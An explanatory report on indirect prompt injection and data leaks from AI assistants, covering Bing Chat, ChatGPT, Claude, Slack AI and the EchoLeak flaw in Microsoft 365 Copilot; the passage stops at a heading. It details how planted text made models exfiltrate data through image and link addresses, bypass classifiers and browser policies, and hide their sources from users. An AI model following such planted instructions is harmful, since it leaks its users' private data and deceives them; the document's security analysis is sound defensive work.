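# Data leaks from AI assistants through planted instructions and poisoned memory

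## How planted text makes an assistant leak data

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini is a chat program built on a large language model, which is software that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. Over the past few years, vendors have connected these assistants to email, files, calendars and the web, so that people can ask them to summarize the week's messages or answer questions from a company's documents. That access also lets a stranger steer the assistant by placing text where it will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a shared file. The text can influence the assistant as if the user had typed it. Security researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection, and the text is a planted instruction. One of the results researchers have demonstrated most widely is a leak, in which the assistant sends some of its user's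 data to whoever wrote the text.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, coined the term prompt injection in 2022. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named the indirect kind in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues instead hid instructions in text that a model would fetch for somebody else, and the attack worked against Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, and other systems. The user is the victim of such an attack, which separates prompt injection from jailbreaking, where users try to get a model to break its own rules. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complained that developers who confuse the two tend to ignore the problem because they think the worst outcome is a chatbot that embarrasses its maker.

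### One stream of text

The weakness starts with how a model receives its input. When someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the software around the model joins the developer's standing instructions, the earlier messages, the question and the text of the page end to end (Microsoft, 2025, describes this step in an account of its own defences). The result is the model's context, which is all the text it is given when it answers. The context is one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and it contains both the user's words and those of whoever wrote the page.

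Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types a command into a website form and the site's database runs it. Programmers solved SQL injection by writing queries with marked slots, and the database engine treats anything in a slot as a value that it cannot execute. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model offers no way to build such a slot, because there are no "data" or "instructions" inside a model, only a next token to predict. He doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that holds its user's privileges and that an outsider can talk into using them.

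Developers label each message by role: "system" for their own standing instructions, "user" for the person typing, and "tool" for anything the software has fetched. They then train models to rank the roles in that order when instructions conflict, a scheme that *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes in detail. But the labels are tokens in the same stream as the messages, and models follow the ranking only through training, with no other software to enforce it. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), role labels, delimiters and written warnings are useful engineering but "do not create a hard security boundary".

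Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much four models rely on the labels that mark where text comes from. They put identical passages of ordinary web text under each label in turn and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the wording never changed, the probe could learn only the trace left by the label. They then took text in the style of a user's message and labelled it as tool output, as a planted instruction would be. Despite the label, the probes gave an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent that the text came from the user, and never more than 20 per cent that it came from a tool. In a separate test of 1,000 attempts to make an assistant send away a file, the success rate was 2 per cent where the probe classified the planted command least strongly as user text,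 and 70 per cent where it did so most strongly.

All four are open models that anyone can download, and Ye and colleagues left larger ones to future work, so those percentages do not carry over to Copilot or ChatGPT. Their explanation may, however. They argue that a model can do well on a test made of familiar attacks and then fail on a rephrased one because it has learnt what old attacks look like but not how to track who is speaking.

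Not everyone thinks the remedy has to be a hard boundary inside the model. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu compare the assistant to a customer-service worker whom strangers constantly try to mislead. They expect that a sufficiently intelligent model could resist such pressure better than a person does, but say this is not always feasible or affordable. They therefore want designers to limit the damage when the manipulation works. David C agrees that designers should do this, even if he and they differ on how well models could resist.

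### Three conditions for a leak

A model can follow a planted instruction without leaking anything. Microsoft notes that outside text is in the context so that it can influence the answer, and counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as a data leak. In June 2025, Willison described three conditions that a leak requires, which he called the "lethal trifecta": the assistant has access to private data, it is exposed to text that outsiders control, and it has an exit channel through which it can communicate with the outside.

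An invented case shows how the conditions work together. Anna keeps the accounts of a small firm. Her assistant can search her mailbox, and it answers her in a browser window that can show pictures. A stranger sends her an email that looks like a routine supplier's notice about the firm's coming office move. The email contains instructions to include a picture from the stranger's website in any answer about the move, with a figure from the firm's payroll written into the picture's address. Anna skims the subject line and never opens the email.

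On Thursday Anna asks the assistant what is happening with the move. The software searches her mailbox, finds five messages that mention the move, including the stranger's, and adds them to the context along with anything else that seems relevant. The model writes a sensible summary, but it also follows the stranger's instructions and adds a Markdown image to its answer. A Markdown image is a line of text that makes the chat window load a picture from a web address. This address contains the payroll figure, so when Anna's browser requests the picture, the stranger reads the figure in the website's log. Anna sees the summary and perhaps a broken-image icon.

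The theft fails if any one condition is missing. If the assistant had been unable to search the mailbox or anything else private, the model might still have added the picture, but the picture's address would have contained nothing worth stealing. If the search had skipped messages from unknown senders, the planted sentences would never have reached the model. If the chat window had refused to load pictures from unfamiliar sites, the stranger would still have fooled the model but would have received no data.

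Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported on his blog Embrace The Red, in *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*, that Microsoft's test site for language models would display images from any web address, so a conversation could leak through them. He rated the flaw only medium in severity because the site did not yet have a feature that could bring an outsider's text into the chat.

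Microsoft lists three exit channels besides images: a link that the user clicks, a tool call by which the assistant writes to somewhere public, and covert channels, in which an outsider learns something by noticing whether the assistant used a tool. Data can also leave in a file that the assistant shares. Willison named fourteen products in which he had seen such leaks reported between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app. He wrote that vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the exit. Closing one exit stops the reported leak, but it leaves the model as easy to mislead as before and protects the user only until somebody finds another exit.

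### How the text gets in, and how long it stays

In Anna's case, the stranger's email reached the model because a search picked it up. In this step, called retrieval, the assistant fetches emails, files or pages that seem relevant to a question and adds them to the context. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, explains that products need retrieval because a model's training does not include a company's internal documents, so the software has to supply them when a question is asked. The user therefore does not choose what the model reads. A stranger can improve the odds that an email is retrieved by writing about subjects the victim is likely to ask about, and needs only an address to write to, not access to the assistant.

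Connectors, which let an assistant read or act in another account such as Gmail or Google Drive, increase the risk of a leak because a single one can meet more than one of Willison's conditions. A mailbox holds private data and accepts text from anybody, and if the assistant may send messages from it, data can also leave that way. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* quotes a 2026 Menlo report on consumers' use of AI, in which 36 per cent had given agents access to their email, 29 per cent to cloud storage and 27 per cent to calendars.

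The third route is memory, the notes that some assistants keep about a user from one chat to the next. Greshake and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an attack could outlast a conversation if the injected text were copied into these notes. A note that an outsider has caused the assistant to write is called a poisoned memory. Suppose the email to Anna had led her assistant to save a note instead of adding a picture. The note would remain even if she deleted the email that afternoon. It could enter the context months later in a chat about something else, with nothing in the conversation to link it to the email.

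### What "zero-click" means

These flaws are usually reported as either zero-click or one-click. A one-click leak requires the victim to follow a single link, such as one the assistant put in its answer. A zero-click leak happens without the victim clicking a link or opening a message, as when Anna's browser fetched the picture automatically.

A zero-click attack can still depend on the victim using the assistant. Anna had to ask about the office move. For EchoLeak, the best-known zero-click case, Reddy and Gujral assume that the victim is an employee who at least occasionally asks Copilot to do something as part of normal work. ReLeak, a later set of Copilot flaws, also depends on a request. According to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, the planted command takes effect when the victim asks Copilot to manage the inbox. This requirement does little to protect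 someone who uses an assistant every day, but it distinguishes these flaws from older zero-click attacks on phones, some of which needed only the arrival of a message.

The standard records of software flaws don't make this difference clear. A CVE number identifies a single flaw in a public catalogue, so that vendors, researchers and customers know they mean the same one. CVSS is a system for rating a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit organisation, owns and manages it, according to the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database.

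Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces EchoLeak's record, which gives it a score of 9.3 and lists user interaction as "none". The version of CVSS used for that score allowed only "none" or "required". According to Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming*, version 4 divides "required" into active steps, which the victim takes deliberately, and passive ones, which are part of routine use, such as logging in. Asking an assistant an everyday question looks much more like passive interaction than like none.

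### Four levels of evidence

A CVSS score rates how severe a flaw would be if exploited. It doesn't measure whether any attacker has exploited it, and accounts of AI leaks often confuse the two. Four levels of evidence distinguish a flaw's potential severity from its actual use in attacks.

The lowest level of evidence is a demonstration, in which researchers produce the leak on a live product using their own test accounts and data. This shows that the leak was possible on that day in that set-up. The next level is a flaw that the vendor has confirmed by repairing it, issuing a CVE number or acknowledging the report. Confirmation rules out a mistake by the researchers, but it doesn't show whether there were any victims. EchoLeak is at this level because Microsoft issued the CVE number itself, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, entered "none" under exploitation on 14 June 2025, according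 to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

The next level up is an attempt seen in the wild, where someone other than a researcher has planted instructions in real pages or messages. Studies such as *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) try to measure how common these attempts are and what they target. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) separates the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, and notes that a detector that finds an injection does not show whether the attack worked. Only the highest level, a confirmed theft, means that a real victim's data has reached a real attacker.

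Most of the famous cases are at the first two levels. ReLeak is one, because Microsoft has patched the flaws and the researchers who found them saw no sign of real attacks. Another is a flaw in Slack's AI features that the security firm PromptArmor discovered. *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, classifies the flaw as a plausible future harm rather than a realised one because Slack patched it before anyone documented damage. The monitor generates these labels with AI.

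"No evidence of exploitation" is less reassuring when victims were unlikely to notice an attack. Reddy and Gujral write that in EchoLeak, the victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image, and the planted email told Copilot not to mention it. Victims would therefore have had no reason to report a leak. Any evidence would mostly be in the logs of the vendor or the victim's employer.

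## Leaks through images and links, 2023–2024

Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023 with a sidebar in its Edge browser, where users could ask the assistant about the page they had open. If the user allowed it, the software added the page's text to the assistant's context. Anyone who could write on the page could therefore add text to the context, which made Bing Chat an obvious first target.

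### Bing Chat and the open page

Greshake and colleagues used the sidebar for their tests on a live product. They wrote instructions into comments in a page's code, which browsers don't display, then opened the page on their own computer and chatted with Bing Chat as a user would. They avoided planting instructions where a stranger's assistant might retrieve them. According to Greshake's demonstration site, a user could trigger the instructions by talking to Bing Chat about anything while the page was open. Greshake told Vice that Bing inserted some content from the current tab when a sidebar conversation began, and that Microsoft had not made clear how it chose that content.

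One set of planted instructions directed the model to find out the user's real name and pass it on. The researchers imagined a government planting such text on a page that journalists or whistle-blowers were likely to visit, in order to identify them. In the published session, a researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, asked whether the user had plans, then asked about the user's work. When the user claimed to be a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their real name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to a supposedly exclusive online community. The link's address contained a "code" that Bing Chat had made from the name.

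The planted text gave the model a goal and instructed it to be persuasive without raising suspicion. The model itself came up with the mentions of weather, journalism and online communities. If a user declined to give a name, the model could ask again later in the conversation.

This leak worked only if the victim typed the name and then clicked the link. A weakness in Bing Chat's filters was more worrying. At the time, Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but the same kind of text got through when it arrived in a web page. Microsoft was screening what the user typed but apparently not what the software fetched. Greshake's site also records one countermeasure, which stopped Bing Chat from reading pages on GitHub's web-hosting service, where the researchers kept their demonstration. It did not block instructions on other websites.

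### The picture that carries data out

In *Bing Chat*, a post on Embrace the Red, Johann Rehberger describes a leak he found in the same sidebar that didn't need the personal questions or the click. Bing Chat could include Markdown images in its answers, and the browser would load them from any address.

Rehberger's demonstration used a page that contained a secret and, elsewhere, planted text that an outsider could have added as a user comment or an advertisement. When the user opened the page and started chatting, the planted text entered the context and the model began following it at once. The user saw no image for the next two turns, a delay Rehberger had built in to show how much control the text gave him. The model then answered with a Markdown image whose address ended in an encoded summary of the page and the conversation, including the secret. When the browser requested the image,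 Rehberger's server recorded the address.

Browsers don't give a comment on an ordinary web page access to the rest of that page. Bing Chat could read the whole page and write an address containing what it had read, so the comment's author gained that access through the chatbot.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 8 April 2023, and on 15 June Microsoft told him it had been fixed. His earlier attacks no longer worked. He also noticed that Bing Chat's web page now came with a Content Security Policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images and other content. The policy allowed images only from a few of Microsoft's own addresses. He cautioned that Microsoft might have made other changes he could not see.

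The policy works because the browser enforces it regardless of what the model writes. It also prevents the assistant from showing pictures from anywhere outside its list of permitted sites. An attacker can still leak data by finding a way to pass it through one of those sites.

### The same flaw elsewhere

ChatGPT had the same weakness. The researcher Roman Samoilenko found it at the end of March 2023, and Rehberger found it independently a few days later, according to Rehberger's 2023 post *ChatGPT Plugins*. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) explains that Samoilenko's website added instructions to any text a visitor copied, so a visitor who pasted that text into ChatGPT pasted the instructions too. The image used for the leak was a single pixel, too small to notice.

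Plugins, which were add-ons that let ChatGPT use outside services, removed the need for pasting because some of them fetched web pages or video transcripts. Rehberger showed that text in a fetched page could make ChatGPT summarise the conversation and send the summary out in an image address. The data he received included a password-like phrase that the user had typed earlier in the chat. Plugins that could open the user's accounts put more than the chat at risk. In *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, also on Embrace the Red, he used a web page to make ChatGPT fetch the user's email and send out a summary of it through a second plugin.

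Rehberger's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* (2023) describes an attack on Claude through an uploaded file. The file was a short biography of Albert Einstein with instructions planted in the middle. Uploading it for a summary would have leaked a digest of the user's earlier messages in that conversation.

Two of the affected products were testing tools for developers, and both could leak the conversation. Microsoft's Azure AI Playground had no feature that fetched outside text, so the attack described on Embrace The Red depends on the user pasting it in. Google's Generative AI Studio, part of its Vertex AI cloud service, had the same limitation. In *Google Cloud Vertex AI*, on Embrace The Red, Rehberger also rated this flaw medium and thought Google's assessment of high impact and low likelihood made sense.

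GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant in the code editor VS Code that answers developers' questions about the code they are working on, was more exposed than either test bench. Rehberger reports in *GitHub Copilot Chat* on Embrace the Red that a comment in a source file could make the assistant send out parts of the earlier conversation, including names and codes. Explaining unfamiliar code is an ordinary use of the assistant, and that code is often written by someone else.

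Willison, in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, described the case as another example of a flaw he had been tracking, which had already appeared in Google Bard, Google's NotebookLM and the writing assistant Writer.com.

### What the fixes changed

Every fix Rehberger could observe blocked a route for leaking data without changing the model, but some fixes blocked much more than others.

Google's fix was the most complete. Generative AI Studio stopped rendering links and images and displayed them as plain text instead. Rehberger thought this was probably the best possible fix for security, especially in a tool whose users don't need images.

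In Azure AI Playground, Microsoft's software inserted a space into an image's Markdown so that the chat window no longer displayed it as an image. This also stops data from leaking through images, provided the software catches every form of image the window would otherwise display.

Anthropic kept images but made the user click "Show Image" before the browser loaded one, so a leak now took one click instead of none. Rehberger called the fix imperfect but accepted that it stopped data from leaving automatically. The protection depends on whether the user hesitates before clicking a button in an answer they asked for, and little on the screen gives them a reason to.

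Accounts differ on how GitHub fixed Copilot Chat. Rehberger, who confirmed the fix with GitHub in June 2024, thought that the assistant no longer displayed Markdown images. Willison wrote that GitHub had disabled images only from untrusted domains. If Willison was right, attackers could still have looked for ways to leak data through the permitted sites. A later case showed the risk. In June 2025, a researcher at Legit Security found a new image leak in the version of Copilot Chat built into GitHub's website. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes it as exposing secrets and source code from private projects. The researcher used GitHub's own infrastructure to get past the site's Content Security Policy. GitHub then disabled all images in Copilot Chat, which is close to what Google had done in 2023.

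A fix in one version of a product also didn't carry over to the others. Anthropic closed the original Claude report in July 2023. In December 2024, Willison (2024) relayed a researcher's announcement that Anthropic had fixed an image leak in Claude's iPhone app. Flaws may also return after a repair. *Trust No AI* (2024), a paper on prompt injection, cites a post by Rehberger on Google AI Studio whose title refers to a "possible regression".

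### OpenAI's link check

OpenAI took longer than the others to act and chose a different method. It first told Rehberger that displaying images was a feature and that it planned no change, but he kept demonstrating the problem as ChatGPT gained new abilities. On 12 December 2023, according to SecurityWeek, he published a demonstration using a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that any paying user could configure for a particular task. His custom GPT offered to play noughts and crosses, asked for the player's email address and password, and sent them out in an image address. This was not strictly a planted instruction, since the person who configures a custom GPT is supposed to write its instructions, but the data left by the same route.

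Later that month, Rehberger demonstrated the leak live on a consenting volunteer, and it still worked. The next morning it mostly didn't. He explains in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, on Embrace the Red, that the ChatGPT web page now sent a picture's address to an OpenAI server before displaying the picture. If the server replied that the address was unsafe, the page did not load the picture and the outsider's site received nothing.

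With its list for Bing Chat, Microsoft only had to check who owned the site an image came from. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to keep showing images from any site, so it had to check whether the image's address contained somebody's data. This is much harder because web addresses are full of codes and parameters that outsiders can't interpret, and a short piece of data can look like part of an ordinary file name.

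Rehberger couldn't determine how the server checked image addresses. He guessed that it might look up whether the picture was already in Bing's search index. He tried addresses that each carried one character. Nine of the 36 letters and digits passed the check, and he managed to send a two-letter word. A leak at that rate is slow and rather conspicuous, and he considered the change a step in the right direction. He suggested limiting the number of pictures in each answer, which would make such leaks even less useful.

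The second gap was wider. The check ran in the web page, so each of OpenAI's apps needed its own version. The iPhone app did not have one yet, so data still leaked there. Rehberger would have preferred a check on OpenAI's servers, which would have covered every app, but he supposed the company had wanted answers to appear without delay. Willison (2023), commenting on the same post, called the approach "half-baked" and predicted that somebody would find a way to disguise data well enough to pass the check.

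Several people reported getting past the check. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, a June 2024 paper, stated that OpenAI had only partially mitigated the image leak and that the paper's own techniques for extracting data would work through it. Tenable (2025), a security company, reported a way past the check to OpenAI in December 2024, and OpenAI had not deployed a fix when Tenable published its advisory. Rehberger also got past the check in an attack on ChatGPT's memory, which a later section covers.

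OpenAI has since said that its link safeguards are meant to stop an assistant from quietly leaking user-specific data through the web addresses it fetches. The company does not claim that they make a page's contents trustworthy or stop a site from manipulating the user, and it treats them as one layer of defense among several.

### Leaks that wait for a click

An assistant that shows no pictures can still leak data through a link that the user clicks. In January 2024, Willison noted a flaw in Amazon Q, Amazon's assistant for businesses, that let planted instructions make it produce a link with the earlier conversation in its address. Amazon responded by preventing the assistant from producing links. Rehberger reported a related leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot in the first two months of that year. His post *Microsoft Copilot*, on Embrace the Red, describes how an email led Copilot to search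 the user's other messages and hide what it found in a link, using characters the user could not see.

The Slack case of August 2024 is the most instructive of the link leaks because the researchers and the company publicly disagreed about how serious it was.

Slack is a workplace messaging service where conversations take place in channels. Every member of a company's workspace can search and read public channels, but only invited members can read private ones. Slack AI answers questions using the messages that the person asking can access, including those in public channels the person has never joined.

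PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes a scenario in which a developer has saved an API key in a private channel with no other members. An API key is a password that one program uses to access another. The attacker is in the same workspace but can't see the private channel. The attacker creates a public channel, invites nobody and posts a single message. Other people would find the public channel only by searching for it, and in a company with many channels they probably wouldn't.

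The message mentions the service the key belongs to so that it will match a question about the key. It also contains instructions to answer any such question with an error notice and a link that includes the key in its address. The attacker doesn't need to know the key, because the model will fill it in.

Later, the developer asks Slack AI for the key. Slack AI retrieves the developer's note and the attacker's message and places both in the same context. The model follows the instructions in the message. The developer sees a notice that something has failed to load, with a link to log in again, instead of the key. If the developer clicks the link, the browser sends the whole address, including the key, to the attacker's website.

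The leak was possible because Slack AI combined a stranger's text with a private note and could include a link to any website in its answer. This broke none of Slack's access rules, since the attacker never got into the private channel and Slack AI used only material the developer was allowed to see.

The developer would also have struggled to work out what had happened. Slack AI is supposed to cite every message that contributes to an answer, but here it cited only the private channel. The attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results either. In a second demonstration, a planted message put a phishing link into a summary of a manager's messages, and Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were fairly random.

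### Two accounts of the Slack flaw

PromptArmor reported the flaw to Slack on 14 August 2024. After several exchanges, Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient. It pointed out that the information requested in the first video had been in a public channel, which all members may search, and called this "intended behavior". Slack was correct about public channels, but its reply did not address PromptArmor's complaint that text in a public channel could be used to extract information from a private one.

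PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. In a statement on 21 August, Slack (2024) said that "under very limited and specific circumstances" a malicious person with an existing account in the same workspace could phish users for certain data. Slack had no evidence at that time of unauthorised access to customer data.

The statement is right about what the attack required. The attacker needed an account in the workspace to post in a public channel, and the key leaked only if the user clicked the link. SC Media therefore reported the flaw as an insider attack. PromptArmor's opening claim, that attackers could steal anything a user put in a private channel, is broader than its evidence. It had demonstrated the theft of one key, using a message written to match a question about that key. It suggested that an attacker might get other secrets without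 naming them, based on other messages about keys that the same search returned.

Still, Slack's phrase "certain data" understates the flaw's scope. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, stressed that the key was only an example, and that an attacker could plant many messages to target many kinds of private information. An attack by an insider is also plausible. PromptArmor pointed to earlier leaks through Slack at Disney, Uber and other companies.

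On the day PromptArmor sent its report, Slack AI began to use uploaded files and documents from connected drives in its answers. PromptArmor thought that an attacker with no account in the workspace could now hide instructions in a PDF and wait for an employee to download it and upload it to Slack. It had finished its tests before the change and never tried this. SC Media asked Salesforce, Slack's owner, about the possibility and got no answer.

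Slack did not say what the patch changed. It may have restricted links, changed which messages enter the context together, or done something else, and each of these would protect against different later attacks. Slack did not directly confirm to SC Media that the patched flaw was the one PromptArmor had described, although its statement referred to a researcher's blog post of the same date.

### How far a demonstration goes

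All of these cases are demonstrations, and they are very strong evidence that the route existed, because one success is enough to prove it. Most of the tests ran on the real product, with whatever filters the vendor had switched on that day, and a server log that contains the secret is hard to dispute.

A successful demonstration doesn't show how often an attack would work. Greshake and colleagues said they had not measured a success rate, which would have required varying the planted text and the user's opening question, repeating each combination many times, and judging how convincing the model remained over a long conversation. They did report that the first draft of their instructions often worked, even with spelling mistakes. Rehberger's posts generally show a working run and don't count failures. A model can respond differently to the same text on different occasions, as Slack AI's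 citations suggest, so one successful run could come from an attack that works nearly every time or only occasionally. Even an attack that works occasionally might be worthwhile for an outsider who can send the same email to ten thousand people.

The list of affected products is similarly limited because researchers publish the attacks that work. A product missing from the list may have resisted attacks or may never have been tested. But the flaw came from a shared design, since different companies using different models gave data the same way out. Willison was still adding to his file of such leaks in 2026, when it held 45 posts.

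When Rehberger's old attack on Bing Chat stopped working, that did not prove Microsoft had fixed the leak, because a different attack might still have worked. He also suspected that Bing Chat had put his test website on some kind of blocklist, which could have made a retest fail even if the leak remained. The Content Security Policy is better evidence of a fix because anyone can inspect it in the browser. Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's check this way, so they can only send it addresses and see which ones pass.

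The researchers also could not tell whether anyone had used these flaws against a real victim. In an image leak, the victim's browser contacts the attacker's website directly, so the vendor may have no record of the request, though it may still have the answer that contained the address. With OpenAI's check, ChatGPT's web page had to send each address to OpenAI first, and Rehberger pointed out that the company could search the resulting records for signs of an attack.

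## EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025

Microsoft had seen most of the techniques in EchoLeak before. Rehberger had reported an image leak in Bing Chat in 2023 and a link leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2024, and by 2025 Copilot had filters and browser rules meant to stop both. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI systems, bypassed them all with a single email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how. The report is now on the website of Cato Networks, where Ravia heads the research group that used to be Aim's.

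Reddy and Gujral's case study is the other long account. They worked only from public material and ran no experiments, so it doesn't independently confirm the attack. The confirmation comes from Microsoft, which repaired the flaw and issued its CVE number.

### What Copilot could read

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions inside Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams. According to Ravia, it could retrieve material from the user's mailbox, stored files and Teams chats, and from the company's internal SharePoint sites.

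Only employees could use Copilot, but anyone could attack it by emailing an employee. Ravia knew of no setting that would have let an administrator block such an email.

The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the earlier conversation, the files and messages Copilot had just retrieved, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. This was a good deal less than the user could open. The planted text told the model to pick the most sensitive item in its context, so what could be leaked depended largely on what the victim had asked. Rehberger's 2024 attack went further, because his email made Copilot search for other messages.

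Press coverage made the attack sound more automatic. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), a Fortune article based on an interview with Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss, describes Copilot scanning email in the background and acting on the attacker's message when it finds it. In both Ravia's report and the case study, the attack starts only when the user asks a question that causes Copilot to retrieve the email.

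### An email written to be found

The stranger who wrote to Anna had to guess that she would ask about the office move. Aim found a way to rely less on guessing, which it called RAG spraying. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for a system that answers from documents it has just looked up.

Aim's researchers didn't know how Copilot's search worked, so they reasoned from a common design. In that design, a separate model called an encoder turns each piece of text into a list of numbers that marks a position, and texts about similar things get nearby positions. The software encodes the user's question too and retrieves the pieces nearest to it. A short email occupies one position, so only questions close to its subject will retrieve it. An attacker can cover more positions by sending many emails or, as Aim did, one very long email that the software cuts into pieces and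 encodes separately.

The researchers first considered a subtler method, making small random changes to a text's characters. They expected this to shift the text's position while leaving it readable to a language model. They tested the idea with one of OpenAI's encoders, measuring closeness by cosine similarity, on which identical texts score 1. An altered text could score as low as 0.7 against its original, which was lower than the score between two unrelated phrases, one about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. But an attacker has to know which encoder the target uses to choose the changes well, and Microsoft had not published Copilot's.

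Aim repeated its instructions in the email under a series of headings on ordinary office subjects. Copilot then retrieved the email when asked about various topics. Ravia doesn't say how many questions the team tried or how often Copilot retrieved the email.

### The injection classifier

Microsoft's injection classifier, XPIA, is supposed to catch planted instructions before they reach the model. It let through Aim's email, which addressed its instructions to the employee who received it and never mentioned Copilot or AI.

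Ravia blames a shortage of good training examples of real injections, which can come in many subjects, tones and languages. More examples would help, but detection would still be difficult because business email consists largely of people telling other people what to do. A filter that blocked every message containing an instruction would make Copilot useless for reading mail, so the classifier has to judge whom each instruction is meant for. Aim worded its email so that the instructions seemed meant for the human recipient rather than Copilot. Ravia considers such an email inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect.

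The model might also have refused to follow the planted instructions, but Ravia doesn't report that it ever did. He identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-4 and says the attack depended on its skill at following complicated instructions.

### The removal of outside links

Microsoft had also planned for the possibility that the model would follow the email's instructions. Software removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers before the user could click them. Willison (2025) gives Microsoft credit for allowing only approved internal targets.

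Markdown has more than one way to write a link, however, and the filter recognised only the usual one. When Aim had the model write its link in a less common form, the link passed the filter and the chat window displayed it as normal, so data could leak with one click. Images written in the less common form also passed the filter, which suggested that a zero-click leak might be possible.

Microsoft's rule was right, but it was applied in the wrong place. The filter searched the answer's text for a pattern, while the chat window used a full Markdown reader that recognized link forms the filter didn't cover. If the check runs after the chat window's software has identified each link and its destination, it doesn't depend on how the model wrote the link.

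### The Content Security Policy

The browser blocked the image in Copilot's answer because Aim's server wasn't on the list of allowed sources in the page's Content Security Policy. Microsoft appears to have used the same measure against Rehberger's Bing Chat attack.

But the list of permitted addresses had about thirty entries, and several covered every address under a large Microsoft domain, including SharePoint, where customers set up their own sites. Aim searched the permitted services for one that would forward a request. It found a SharePoint function that fetched content from an outside address on the browser's behalf, but this worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Aim then found a Microsoft Teams service that did the same without an invitation, and pointed the image's address to it. The browser sent the request because Teams was on the list, and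 the Teams service contacted Aim's server with the stolen data in the address.

Willison calls this an open redirect, a page that sends the browser on to another site. But a browser applies the policy again to the new site, so it would probably have blocked the request. In the accounts by Ravia and by Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's own server makes the outside request, which a browser policy can't control, so the policy worked as designed.

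### The citation of sources

Copilot normally names the documents and messages an answer draws on, so a careful user might have wondered why an answer about, say, a contract drew on an email from a stranger. Aim worded its email as if to a human reader and included an instruction never to refer to the email, citing compliance reasons. Copilot left it out of the sources it named.

A citation to the email could not have stopped the leak, since the data would already have gone by the time anyone read it, but it was the user's only real chance to notice. A sentence in the email could suppress the citation, which suggests that Copilot's citations depended on the model's output. Software that listed everything retrieved, regardless of that output, would have shown the email. The year before, PromptArmor had found Slack AI's citations unreliable without trying to suppress them.

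### Does "LLM scope violation" add anything?

Ravia coins the term "LLM scope violation" for the central step of the attack. It means that an outsider's instructions, arriving in untrusted text, make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. He compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged one to open files for it. David C's "confusable deputy" is much the same idea.

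Ravia argues for a separate name because narrow names have helped defenders before. A buffer overflow is a flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. He says singling out one kind, the stack overflow, was important for developing a guard against it called the stack canary, a known value in memory that the program checks for changes. He hopes a precise term for EchoLeak's central step will lead to a precise guard.

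Willison saw no new pattern and no need for a new term. He argued that the problem has always been that a model cannot take account of where its tokens came from.

Of the two Slack demonstrations, the planted message that extracted a developer's API key was a scope violation. The one that put a phishing link into a manager's summary was not, or at least didn't need to be, because it used nobody's private data. A scope violation is therefore a planted instruction that makes use of private data, which happens in practically every leak of this kind. The term describes the harm fairly, but it doesn't identify any mechanism that "planted instruction" doesn't already cover. It also makes clear that consent is the issue, since a user who asks Copilot to send a supplier the latest figures has agreed to their use.

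A scope violation is harder for a guard to detect than a changed stack canary, which sits at a known place in memory where a program can check it. Copilot uses company data in nearly every useful answer, and a violation differs from normal work only in whose words prompted the use. Ye and colleagues' probes suggest that models are bad at keeping track of whose words they are reading. Software can enforce the boundary from outside the model by keeping a stranger's text and the company's files out of the same context. This rule limits retrieval and works without detecting violations. Ravia says that Aim has developed a guardrail that detects scope violations in real time and could protect any assistant of this type, but he gives no test results, and Aim had an obvious commercial interest in scope violations as a category.

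Goldman explains the term slightly differently, as tricking a model into exposing data beyond what it is authorised to handle. This misplaces the fault. Copilot was authorised to read everything it leaked, because its user was, but the sender of the email was not.

### The fix and the score

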